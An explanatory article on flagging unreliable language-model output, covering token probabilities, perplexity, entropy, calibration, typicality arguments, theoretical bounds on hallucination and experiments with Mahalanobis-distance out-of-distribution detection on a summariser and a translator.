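# Using Confidence Scores and Distribution Checks to Flag Unreliable Text from Language Models

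## What confidence and "in distribution" mean for generated text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and this ability also lets it answer questions, summarise articles and translate. Predicting the next piece of text does not itself involve checking whether a sentence is true, so the model writes false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Readers easily miss them. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures silent because the system gives a fluent wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

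Two signals might help identify unreliable text from a language model. One is a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely an answer, claim or token is to be right. The other is a distribution check, which tests whether the text falls within the distribution of the model's training data. "Confident" and "in distribution" each have several meanings, and testing for one provides little information about the others.

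### From a prompt to a perplexity

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The software then picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens:

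p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "It is Sydney." (The capital is Canberra.) With invented probabilities, the four tokens might score like this:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |

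Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09. The right-hand column lists the token log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied. A log-probability is zero if the token was certain and more negative the less likely it was. The average here is −0.60. Reversing its sign and taking the exponential gives the sentence's perplexity, 1.83. This means the text was roughly as predictable to the model as if there had been 1.83 equally likely options at each step.

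Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before it picks a token. Its formula is −Σ p log p, summed over all the options. If the options at the third position were Canberra at 0.60, Sydney at 0.25 and Melbourne at 0.15, the entropy would be 0.94. It would be zero if one city had all the probability. Unlike the log-probability, entropy doesn't depend on which city the model picks.

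If the draw had produced "Canberra", the perplexity would have been 1.47, so in this case the right answer has the lower perplexity. But a longer wrong answer can have a lower perplexity than the short correct one. If the sentence were "The capital city of Australia is Sydney." and every token except "Sydney" had a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would drop to 1.24. The mistake is the same, but perplexity averages over all the tokens, and the others are easy to predict. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this sensitivity to length among the weaknesses of scores built from token probabilities.

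### What "confident" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a model is confident when it puts a high probability on its next token. That probability is informative in a multiple-choice test, where one letter is the whole answer, but less so for free text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can name the French capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The model may split its probability across these openings and appear less confident, even though every version means the same thing.

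Confidence in the meaning requires another measurement. Nakkiran and colleagues, a team at Apple, draw many answers to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each one to a short canonical answer, and count. If 70 of 100 answers come down to "Paris", the confidence in that meaning is 70%. (Semantic entropy, a widely used score, is the entropy over such groups of answers.)

Neither number measures whether an answer is true. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it in 100 answers out of 100. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) separates semantic uncertainty, about which meaning or continuation a prompt calls for, from factual uncertainty, about whether the content is true. One has to measure whether semantic confidence tracks the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues found that in base models, which have had only the initial next-token training,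 the share of answers with the same meaning closely matches the share of correct answers. The match broke down after the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant, and also when the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering. A typical chat product has had this kind of reinforcement learning, so its semantic confidence may not match its accuracy.

Low confidence also has more than one cause. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data. A clear question about an obscure fact produces epistemic uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. No amount of training data will resolve it, because the championship isn't specified.

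*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) shows that on clear questions, errors become much more common as a model's uncertainty rises, but on ambiguous questions the error rate hardly changes. One ambiguous question asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. A model that is uncertain which to give looks unreliable, though either answer would be correct. Even in TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

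Other questions are clear but have many right answers. A model asked to name a desert animal may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and lizards, so each answer gets a low score even though it is right. To separate these cases, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of matched questions for *Why Don't You Know?*. Each set has one version with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They ran 16 confidence methods on five models and measured how well each method ranked good answers above bad ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Plain sequence probability, the product in the formula above, scored 0.58 on questions with one right answer and 0.42 on questions with several. Verbalised confidence, where the model states its confidence in words or numbers, fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

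All 16 methods also got worse when the team mixed in the vague questions. A careful reader might discount that result a little if it stood alone, because the marking scheme counted any response to a vague question as wrong unless it asked for clarification. But every method also got worse on the questions with several right answers, where that objection doesn't apply.

Even an ideal forecaster faces some uncertainty. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial cases where the true probability of each outcome is known. In one, a memo describes a paper submitted to a journal or conference, and the chance of acceptance given that memo is 86%. The best guess is "accepted", which will be wrong for 14% of such memos. The average of this unavoidable error over a task is its Bayes error. No confidence score can raise accuracy above the limit this sets without more information.

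### What "in distribution" can mean

In statistics, a case is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data. This definition is clear enough for a classifier with one labelled training set, but for generated text, people use "in distribution" to describe at least three different properties.

In its oldest use, "in distribution" means that the prompt resembles the training domain, the narrow body of data used to train a model for one task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news. When they gave it CNN articles, it sometimes returned "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. The researchers could determine whether an input was like the training data because they had that data. Perplexity was a poor measure of this similarity, because the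 model gave its outputs on CNN and Daily Mail articles lower perplexity than its outputs on BBC articles. The team got much better results with relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from those of the training examples.

A general chatbot has no single domain like this. Developers pretrain it on one body of text, fine-tune it on example instructions and answers, and then train it further on human preferences or other feedback. Wang and colleagues argue that "out of distribution" is meaningless unless one specifies the training stage. A coding request in an odd format may be common in the pretraining text but rare in the instruction data. Any failure is then likely to be in following the instruction, even though the model has the knowledge.

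Other people use "in distribution" to mean that the text, or the facts in it, occur somewhere in the training corpus, which is all the text used for pretraining. Outsiders often can't check this, since many developers don't disclose the corpus. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that these corpora are so large that it is hard to define what a model has *not* seen. Even with full access, finding a sentence in the corpus would not mean it was true. A corpus scraped from the web could easily contain people claiming that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A correct sentence may also be absent from the corpus even though the same fact appears there in many other phrasings.

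In the remaining sense, a text is in distribution if it is typical of what the model writes. This is the sense that fails as an error detector, for a mathematical reason.

A token's surprise is its negative log-probability. When software samples a token from the model's probabilities, the expected surprise is, by definition, the entropy at that position. Some tokens are more surprising than expected and some less, but over a long text the differences cancel, so the average surprise, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, approaches the average entropy. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove this for language models in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, without assuming that tokens are independent. They call a text typical when the two averages agree.

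That argument doesn't depend on the text being true, or even good, so by this standard a fluent hallucination is in distribution. The researchers generated long texts with two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and in every case they show, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. This held even for very long outputs, which can be repetitive and ungrammatical. By contrast, an excerpt from a *Harper's Magazine* article was clearly atypical for Llama. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) uses the same pattern to detect machine-written text, since model outputs form a compact cluster and human writing falls outside it.

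The theorem applies to long texts, and a four-token answer can be far from the average. In the Australian example, "Sydney" had a surprise of 1.39 at a position with an entropy of 0.94. If that gap helps to catch the error, it does so as a confidence score, and one would have to show that such gaps tend to accompany mistakes. The theorem also assumes that tokens are drawn at random, while some systems always take the most probable token. The check still can't distinguish correct text from incorrect text in those systems, because the surprise of the top token never exceeds the entropy, so both kinds of text look typical or more predictable than typical.

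Text that is *too* predictable can indicate what was in the model's training data. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had a log-perplexity below Llama's average entropy, and Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised them. They suggest that any long book excerpt with this property almost certainly comes from the training data. Two famous novels are weak evidence for "almost certainly", but the idea is plausible.

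### How to judge a flag

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers scored at 70% should be correct. Since a single answer is either right or wrong, researchers check calibration by grouping answers with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. As Dai and colleagues point out, reporting the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated. But if a model gets 80% of its answers right, labeling every answer "80%" doesn't help the reader decide which ones to doubt.

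A flag also needs a score that can rank cases. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The "positive" cases are whatever one wants to find, such as errors or out-of-domain texts. When Ren and colleagues used perplexity to distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

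Using a score requires choosing a threshold. In selective generation, a system releases an output only when its score passes the threshold, and otherwise withholds or flags it. Ren and colleagues adapted the term from earlier work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of outputs released without a flag. A stricter threshold should lower both the error rate among released outputs and the coverage, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

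Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a flag marks 22 answers, 14 of them wrong. The other 78 go out with 6 errors among them, so the error rate falls from 20% to 7.7% at 78% coverage. Flagging 22 answers at random would have left the expected error rate at 20%. The flag also marks 8 correct answers. Treated as a score with only two values, it has an AUROC of 0.80, counting ties as half.

The same flag produces a larger share of false alarms on a more accurate model. Suppose only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and the flag still marks 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It now marks 14 wrong answers and 98 correct ones, so seven flags out of eight are false alarms, even though the AUROC is the same as before. A reader who checks a few flagged answers and finds nothing wrong could reasonably start to ignore the rest.

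Three empirical questions remain. Can anyone make this judgement, in any of these senses, for text from a general language model? If so, does showing readers the result help them catch errors? And can the same signal help the model reason better, by changing what it writes next or which answer it chooses?

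## What theory says about probability, novelty and truth

A probability threshold doesn't reliably separate text that is in distribution from text that isn't. Training a generative model raises the probability of its training examples, but doesn't guarantee a low probability for examples unlike them. The clearest demonstrations come from image models, where there is no dispute about which images the model was trained on.

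### Why the most probable output is not typical

Some image generators can compute a likelihood for any picture, much as a language model can for any text. One of them, Glow, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but gave a *higher* likelihood to pictures of house numbers from another set, SVHN, than to its own training photographs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses this result and a second puzzle, which is that the model never generates house numbers even though it gives them such a high likelihood. Similarly, another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest likelihood to a completely black image but never generated one.

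A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which makes it about 11 million times less likely. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, and together they turn up in 8% of trials, while all heads almost never occurs. If someone reports 100 heads in a row, it is sensible to conclude that they used a different coin, even though that is the most probable sequence for this one.

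For this coin the entropy is 0.67 per toss, but the average surprise of 100 heads is 0.51 per toss, so the sequence is far too predictable to be typical. Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that the images of house numbers are atypical for the same reason. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a model were a simple bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the most likely image would be at the centre, but nearly all samples would lie about 55 standard deviations away from it (the square root of 3,072).

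They therefore built a test for likelihoods that are either too high or too low. It compares the average surprise of a batch of new images with the average over the training images, and flags the batch if the gap in either direction exceeds a threshold. The test caught the outside images in several of the hard cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. It also misses outside data whose typical outputs fall within the model's own typical set. That set grows with the model's entropy, so it is likely to be large for a language model, which has to cover an enormous variety of text.

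Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, offer another explanation, and note that other researchers have contested the one based on typicality. For images, a likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. A region can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability if its volume is tiny. For example, a model might put 99.9% of its probability on a broad, thin sheet and 0.1% on a thread as thin as the sheet. If the sheet is 10,000 times wider than it is thick, the density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, even though only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thread.

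Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so they can lie along such a thread. This would explain why the paradox appears only when the outside images are simpler than the training images. Kamkari and colleagues used this idea to build a test that accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it extends in many directions. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood alone separated the CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.063, which means the house numbers nearly always had the higher likelihood. Adding the second condition raised the AUROC to 0.936. Reversing the likelihood rule would not fix the problem, because likelihood alone already ranked the two sets correctly when the generator was trained on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.987.

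The score of 0.936 is slightly optimistic because the team plotted the best combination of the test's two thresholds for each rate of false alarms. In practice, a user would have to choose the thresholds without having seen the outside images. The test also did less well on celebrity faces, where the AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.655.

Only part of this applies to text. A language model gives each string an actual probability, so a string's likelihood is its chance of coming up, with no volume to multiply by. The sheet and the thread therefore have no direct counterpart in text. Kamkari and colleagues' test works only for normalizing flows and diffusion models, which ordinary chatbots don't use to produce text. But the coin argument applies fully, because tokens, like tosses, are discrete. A run of very predictable tokens can be more probable than any particular passage of ordinary prose and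 still look nothing like the training data. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee a match with the training domain either, since the BBC summariser gave lower perplexity to its outputs on other outlets' articles.

### Why a calibrated model must make things up

The discussion so far applies to true and false statements alike. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) ask how often a model must write false statements under ideal conditions. They assume that every training document is true, the world never changes, and there is no prompt to mislead the model.

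They restrict the question to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If that post isn't in the training data, nothing else there shows whether she had tuna or soup.

The theory assumes a finite list of all the statements anyone might make. A source, such as people's posts about their lunches, produces some of these statements, each with its own frequency *p*. The statements the source can produce are facts, and the rest are hallucinations, which form the set *H*. The corpus is a random sample of *n* statements from the source. The model learns from the corpus and then produces statements with its own frequencies, *g*.

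*U* is the set of possible statements that the corpus lacks. The missing mass, *p(U)*, is the chance that the next statement from the source belongs to this set. Nobody can observe it directly, but a classic method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it by dividing the number of facts that occur exactly once in the corpus by the size of the corpus. If 200 facts occur only once in a corpus of 1,000 posts, the missing mass is about 0.2. Kalai and Vempala call these facts monofacts.

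A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the probability it gives to each group of equally probable statements matches the average probability that the source gives them. This is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every possible statement the same probability would meet it. Miscalibration, *Mis*, is the share of the model's probability that would have to move for all the groups to match.

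The argument is then roughly as follows. Statements from outside the corpus will make up 20% of the source's output, so they must make up about 20% of a calibrated model's output. The model can't distinguish which of these statements are facts, and vastly more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state the result in a convenient form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

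g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis(g, p) − K(n + 1) / (δ × |U|)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| g(H) | Hallucination rate, the share of the model's output that is false | the unknown |
| p(U) | Missing mass | 0.2 |
| Mis(g, p) | Miscalibration of the model relative to the source | 0.02 |
| K | The most facts that the source could contain | 10,000 |
| n | Number of statements in the corpus | 1,000 |
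| δ | Accepted chance that the bound fails | 0.05 |
| Size of U | Number of possible statements that the corpus lacks | 10¹² |

The last term is 10,000 × 1,001 / (0.05 × 10¹²), or about 0.0002. That leaves 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0002, or about 0.18. With 95% probability, at least about 18% of what this model writes is false. The 95% refers to uncertainty about the source, since many sources could have produced the same corpus.

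The last term has *n* in its numerator, so it grows with the corpus. With a million statements instead of a thousand, it would be 0.2, and the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing, even if the missing mass stayed the same. Kalai and Vempala remove *n* by also assuming that the source is expected to produce every unseen statement equally often. The last term then becomes 2K / (δ × |U|), which is 0.0000004 in this example.

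They also describe a calibrated model that only just satisfies the bound, which shows that nobody can improve the bound much. This model memorises the corpus and usually repeats a random statement from it, but at a rate equal to the share of monofacts, it picks a random statement that the corpus lacks. The model would be useless, but it hallucinates no more often than the monofact share.

The bound applies to some hallucinations much better than others. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about someone's lunch state a fact that occurs only once, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements on the subject. The bound doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. A real article usually appears in many places, including CVs, university pages and indexes, so few references are monofacts.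 Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references, and that it may do so for another reason, such as a limited capacity to store them all.

### When a new statement is a false statement

Das and Srivastava found a simpler condition behind the theorem. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its corpus, and the innovation rate, *g(U)*, is the total probability it gives them. One direction of their result is that any model that hallucinates must be innovative, because the corpus contains only facts and every hallucination therefore lies outside it.

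The other direction relies on an assumption from Kalai and Vempala called regular facts, under which every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the corpus. At most *K* of the |*U*| unseen statements are true, so the chance that any particular one is true is at most *K* / |*U*|. With the values in the table, that is one in 100 million, so an innovative model hallucinates with near certainty.

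The hallucination rate is also close to the rate of new output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least g(U) × (1 − K / (δ × |U|)). If 20% of the model's output is new, then with 95% probability at least 19.99999% of its output is false. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so a larger corpus doesn't protect a model that produces new output from hallucinating.

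Das and Srivastava then convert this back into a bound based on missing mass, which is much weaker. The missing mass is divided by K + 1, which in the example turns 0.2 into 0.00002. Subtracting a miscalibration of 0.02 then makes the bound negative. The bound based on the innovation rate is more useful, and a developer with access to the corpus can measure that rate directly.

If this held for real text, anyone who wants to flag errors could check whether a statement occurs in the training data, which would be nearly the same as checking whether it is true. But the result follows partly from how the framework defines a fact. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. A fact is whatever the source can produce, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

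Everything else depends on the assumption of regular facts, which is plainly wrong for much of what people ask language models. Suppose a corpus has thousands of worked additions but lacks both "48,213 + 7,906 = 56,119" and "48,213 + 7,906 = 56,120". Under this assumption, the two are equally likely to be true. But anyone who has learned to add can tell that the first is right, and a model that has learned to add can write new sums without error. The assumption also fails for facts that can be inferred from the corpus. If the corpus contains the post about Alexa Wilkins's sandwich, it follows that she has eaten at Salumeria, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

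Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic from their set of statements and say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that follow a rule. They also allow a looser assumption, in which an unseen statement can be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. But they add that *r* becomes prohibitively large if some of the statements are predictable, such as what certain people eat for lunch.

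In the example, the average unseen statement has at most a one in 100 million chance of being true. If the corpus makes even one unseen statement 99% certain, *r* has to be at least 99 million. In the looser version of Das and Srivastava's theorem, an innovative model is guaranteed to hallucinate with probability 1 − rK / |U|, which falls from near certainty to 1% when *r* is 99 million. The result is the same for any *K* and |U|, because they cancel out. So the looser assumption allows for mild patterns in the facts, but not for patterns strong enough to infer unseen facts from the corpus.

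Das and Srivastava's experiments don't establish how well the result holds when its assumptions aren't met. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews and measured how much of the output was new (the innovation rate). A human and four language models then judged the output. The innovation rate closely tracked the judges' hallucination rate, but the judges decided only whether each text was, or could be, a review, not whether anything in it was true. Small n-gram models produce a lot of incoherent text, so the experiment mostly shows that new output from a weak model tends to be incoherent. The researchers say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

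A reasonable reading is that novelty is a warning sign for arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, but is little help in judging calculations, deductions or paraphrases. The framework also assumes a corpus without errors, so it doesn't cover popular misconceptions, which a model can repeat without producing anything new.

### Testing the link between rare facts and hallucination

Researchers can test the prediction that one-off facts cause hallucinations if they control the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, did this first with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model learned from 10,000 such lists and then generated 10,000 more. A generated list counted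 as a hallucination if it didn't match any entry in the full set of facts.

Miao and Kearns varied the share of monofacts by changing how unevenly the facts repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the share of monofacts. But they did not strictly check the inequality. The exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they used the theory as a guide to the direction of the effects.

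Hallucination rose with the share of monofacts, as predicted, but this is weak evidence for the theory because almost any account of learning would predict more mistakes when each fact appears only once in the training data. A more distinctive prediction is that making a model *less* calibrated, while keeping the share of monofacts fixed, can lower its hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving extra weight to a random part of the training data. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved hallucination in some cases.

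They then fine-tuned small neural language models on samples from a set of 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography included a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the training sample were monofacts. Late in training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy stayed about the same on a separate test, in which the model completed a prompt about a given person. A model trained without the repetition kept getting slightly more accurate on that test, so the lower hallucination rate came at the expense of a small gain in accuracy.

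The 40% figure doesn't hold for every model. Late repetition helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, where repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating at both stages helped none of the four models. GPT-2 has the same basic design as most chatbots, so its results are arguably more relevant. The theory doesn't predict this reversal, and a model's response to miscalibration evidently depends on more than the total amount.

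Miao and Kearns think the extra weight works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it states uncertain ones less often. They acknowledge that the model may bring up the repeated facts too often as a result. A model could also reduce its hallucination rate this way without getting better at telling true statements from false ones.

### Judging validity, and declining to answer

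Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theory beyond arbitrary facts by comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a writer who never errs must implicitly reject every invalid candidate.

To make this precise, they turn a language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Its test consists half of true statements from the source and half of errors picked at random. They prove that

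error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

where miscalibration now means only the gap, at that one threshold, between how much of the model's output and how much of the source's output lies above it.

Suppose the memorising model that Kalai and Vempala described spreads 20% of its probability evenly over 10¹² unseen statements and the other 80% over the 1,000 or fewer statements in its corpus. Each unseen statement gets 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is below the threshold of about 10⁻¹², and each statement in the corpus gets at least 0.0008. So the classifier accepts exactly the statements in the corpus. It rejects every random error, but it also rejects the 20% of true statements that are missing from the corpus. Since true statements make up half the test, the misclassification rate is 10%, which is half the model's hallucination rate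 of 20%.

All of those mistakes involve *true* statements that the model has never seen. When the same classifier judges the model's own output, it makes almost no mistakes, because the statements copied from the corpus are true and at most about one in 100 million of the new ones is. In this idealised world, a model may have to hallucinate in a fifth of its output even though its own probabilities identify almost every hallucination. A minimum rate of hallucination therefore does not limit how well a flag can work. Kalai and Vempala similarly say that their theory is consistent with findings that a model's own signals can reveal its hallucinations. Real text is messier because wording and length also affect a sentence's probability.

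The comparison with a classifier also applies when a model responds to a prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts several terms from this 20%, including one that shrinks slowly as the training set grows. Before subtracting any miscalibration, the guaranteed error rate would be only about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

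Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer, one, can be found by counting, so the training data need not contain it. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out a chain of thought, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. The researchers attribute DeepSeek-V3's failure to a poor fit between the model and the task, perhaps because it reads "DEEPSEEK" as a few multi-letter tokens. Searching the training data for the sentence "DEEPSEEK has one D" would not have helped distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones.

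Kalai and colleagues also answer the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. In their view it is inevitable only for base models. Next-token training minimises the average surprise of the training text. If a base model were miscalibrated at the threshold, one could lower the average surprise just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so training tends to remove the miscalibration. Later training has other goals and needn't preserve calibration. (Grading rules that reward guessing are their explanation for why hallucinations survive it anyway.)

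Their counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable combines a question-answer database with a calculator. The system answers stored questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and calculations, such as 3 + 8. It says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The theorem implies that it must be a badly calibrated model of language, and it is, because people write about many things it never outputs. The calculator also shows that novel text need not be false, since it can produce correct sums that appear in no corpus.

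A database can abstain whenever a question matches no entry, but a language model that paraphrases and infers has no such list to check. To abstain at the right times, it needs a score that is lower for its guesses than for the answers it can support. Whether any available score meets this requirement has to be measured.

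## Experiments on distance from a known training domain

Such a score is easiest to test on a model that does one job and was trained on one known body of text. Researchers can hold back some of that text, add text from other sources, and check whether the score separates the two. Ren and colleagues did this with their BBC summariser and a translator, using relative Mahalanobis distance as the score.

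### How the distance works

Both models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The last layer of each produces a hidden state, a list of hundreds of numbers, for every token. Averaging the encoder's hidden states over all the input tokens gives a list, *z*, that represents the whole input. The decoder's hidden states, averaged the same way, represent the output.

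The next step is to fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in as many dimensions as the list has numbers, to the averages for thousands of texts from the training domain. The Gaussian has a centre, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the numbers vary independently, this means squaring each number's gap from the centre, dividing by that number's variance and adding up the results. A gap therefore counts for less for numbers that vary a lot across the training texts.

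Ren and colleagues then fit a second Gaussian to a broad background of web text, and subtract:

RMD(z) = MD(z; training domain) − MD(z; background)

A positive relative Mahalanobis distance suggests that the text is outside the training domain, and a negative one suggests that it is inside.

The subtraction removes oddities unrelated to the domain. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. In the training domain, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the background text, the first has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, while the second has the same distribution as in the training domain.

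| Text | z | Distance from domain | Distance from background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain article with an odd second number | (0, 3) | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |
| Article from elsewhere | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Relative distance ranks the two articles correctly, whereas plain distance makes the domain article look like the more unusual one. The article's unusual features are equally unusual in both kinds of text, so they cancel out in the relative distance.

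For outputs, the team fits the domain Gaussian to the reference summaries or translations in the training data, and the background Gaussian to the model's own outputs on web text, so it doesn't need reference summaries for web pages. The model's outputs on unfamiliar text also tend to be faulty, which increases the contrast between the two Gaussians.

### The summariser and the translator

The summariser was a fine-tuned version of PEGASUS, a pretrained model. The team tested how well several scores separated new BBC articles from five other sources. These are the AUROCs for scores computed from the outputs:

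| Outside source | Perplexity | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 other news publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

The subtraction added little here, but it helped more with scores computed from the inputs, where it raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828. Averaging perplexity over ten runs, each with random neurons switched off, took ten times as much computing and reached an AUROC of only 0.497 on those articles.

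The translation model was trained on a standard collection of English-French sentence pairs. Perplexity was a poor way to detect text from outside this domain, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66. The relative distance of the input worked better, with AUROCs of 0.84 on medical text, 0.94 on Reddit comments, 0.96 on the Koran and 0.97 on subtitles.

No method detected legal text noticeably better than guessing. The relative distance scored 0.389 on the inputs and 0.355 on the outputs. Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vocabulary. Of the distinct words in a sample of the legal text, 48.8% also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training domain itself. So although the legal text came from another source, its vocabulary was about as familiar as that of the training domain.

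The translator also handled the legal text well. It scored 0.781 there on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1. This was its best score on any of the ten test sets, compared with 0.674 on held-out sentences from its own domain and 0.491 on the Koran. A flag on the legal text would have correctly marked it as coming from outside the training domain, but it would not have helped anyone reading the translation.

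### From distance to quality

Ren and colleagues therefore also tested whether their scores predict output quality. Paid raters rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means no relationship and 1 means full agreement.

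| Source of the article | Perplexity | Relative distance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 0.256 | 0.053 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.186 | 0.177 |
| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.214 |
| Casual chat dialogues | 0.068 | 0.314 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 |

The signs are set so that a positive correlation means the score works as intended. On the dialogues, perplexity gave no detectable information about quality, because a correlation of 0.07 often arises by chance with only 100 summaries. In translation, the decline was smaller and less regular. Perplexity's correlation with BLEURT was 0.309 on held-out sentences and 0.222 on the Koran, but 0.389 on legal text.

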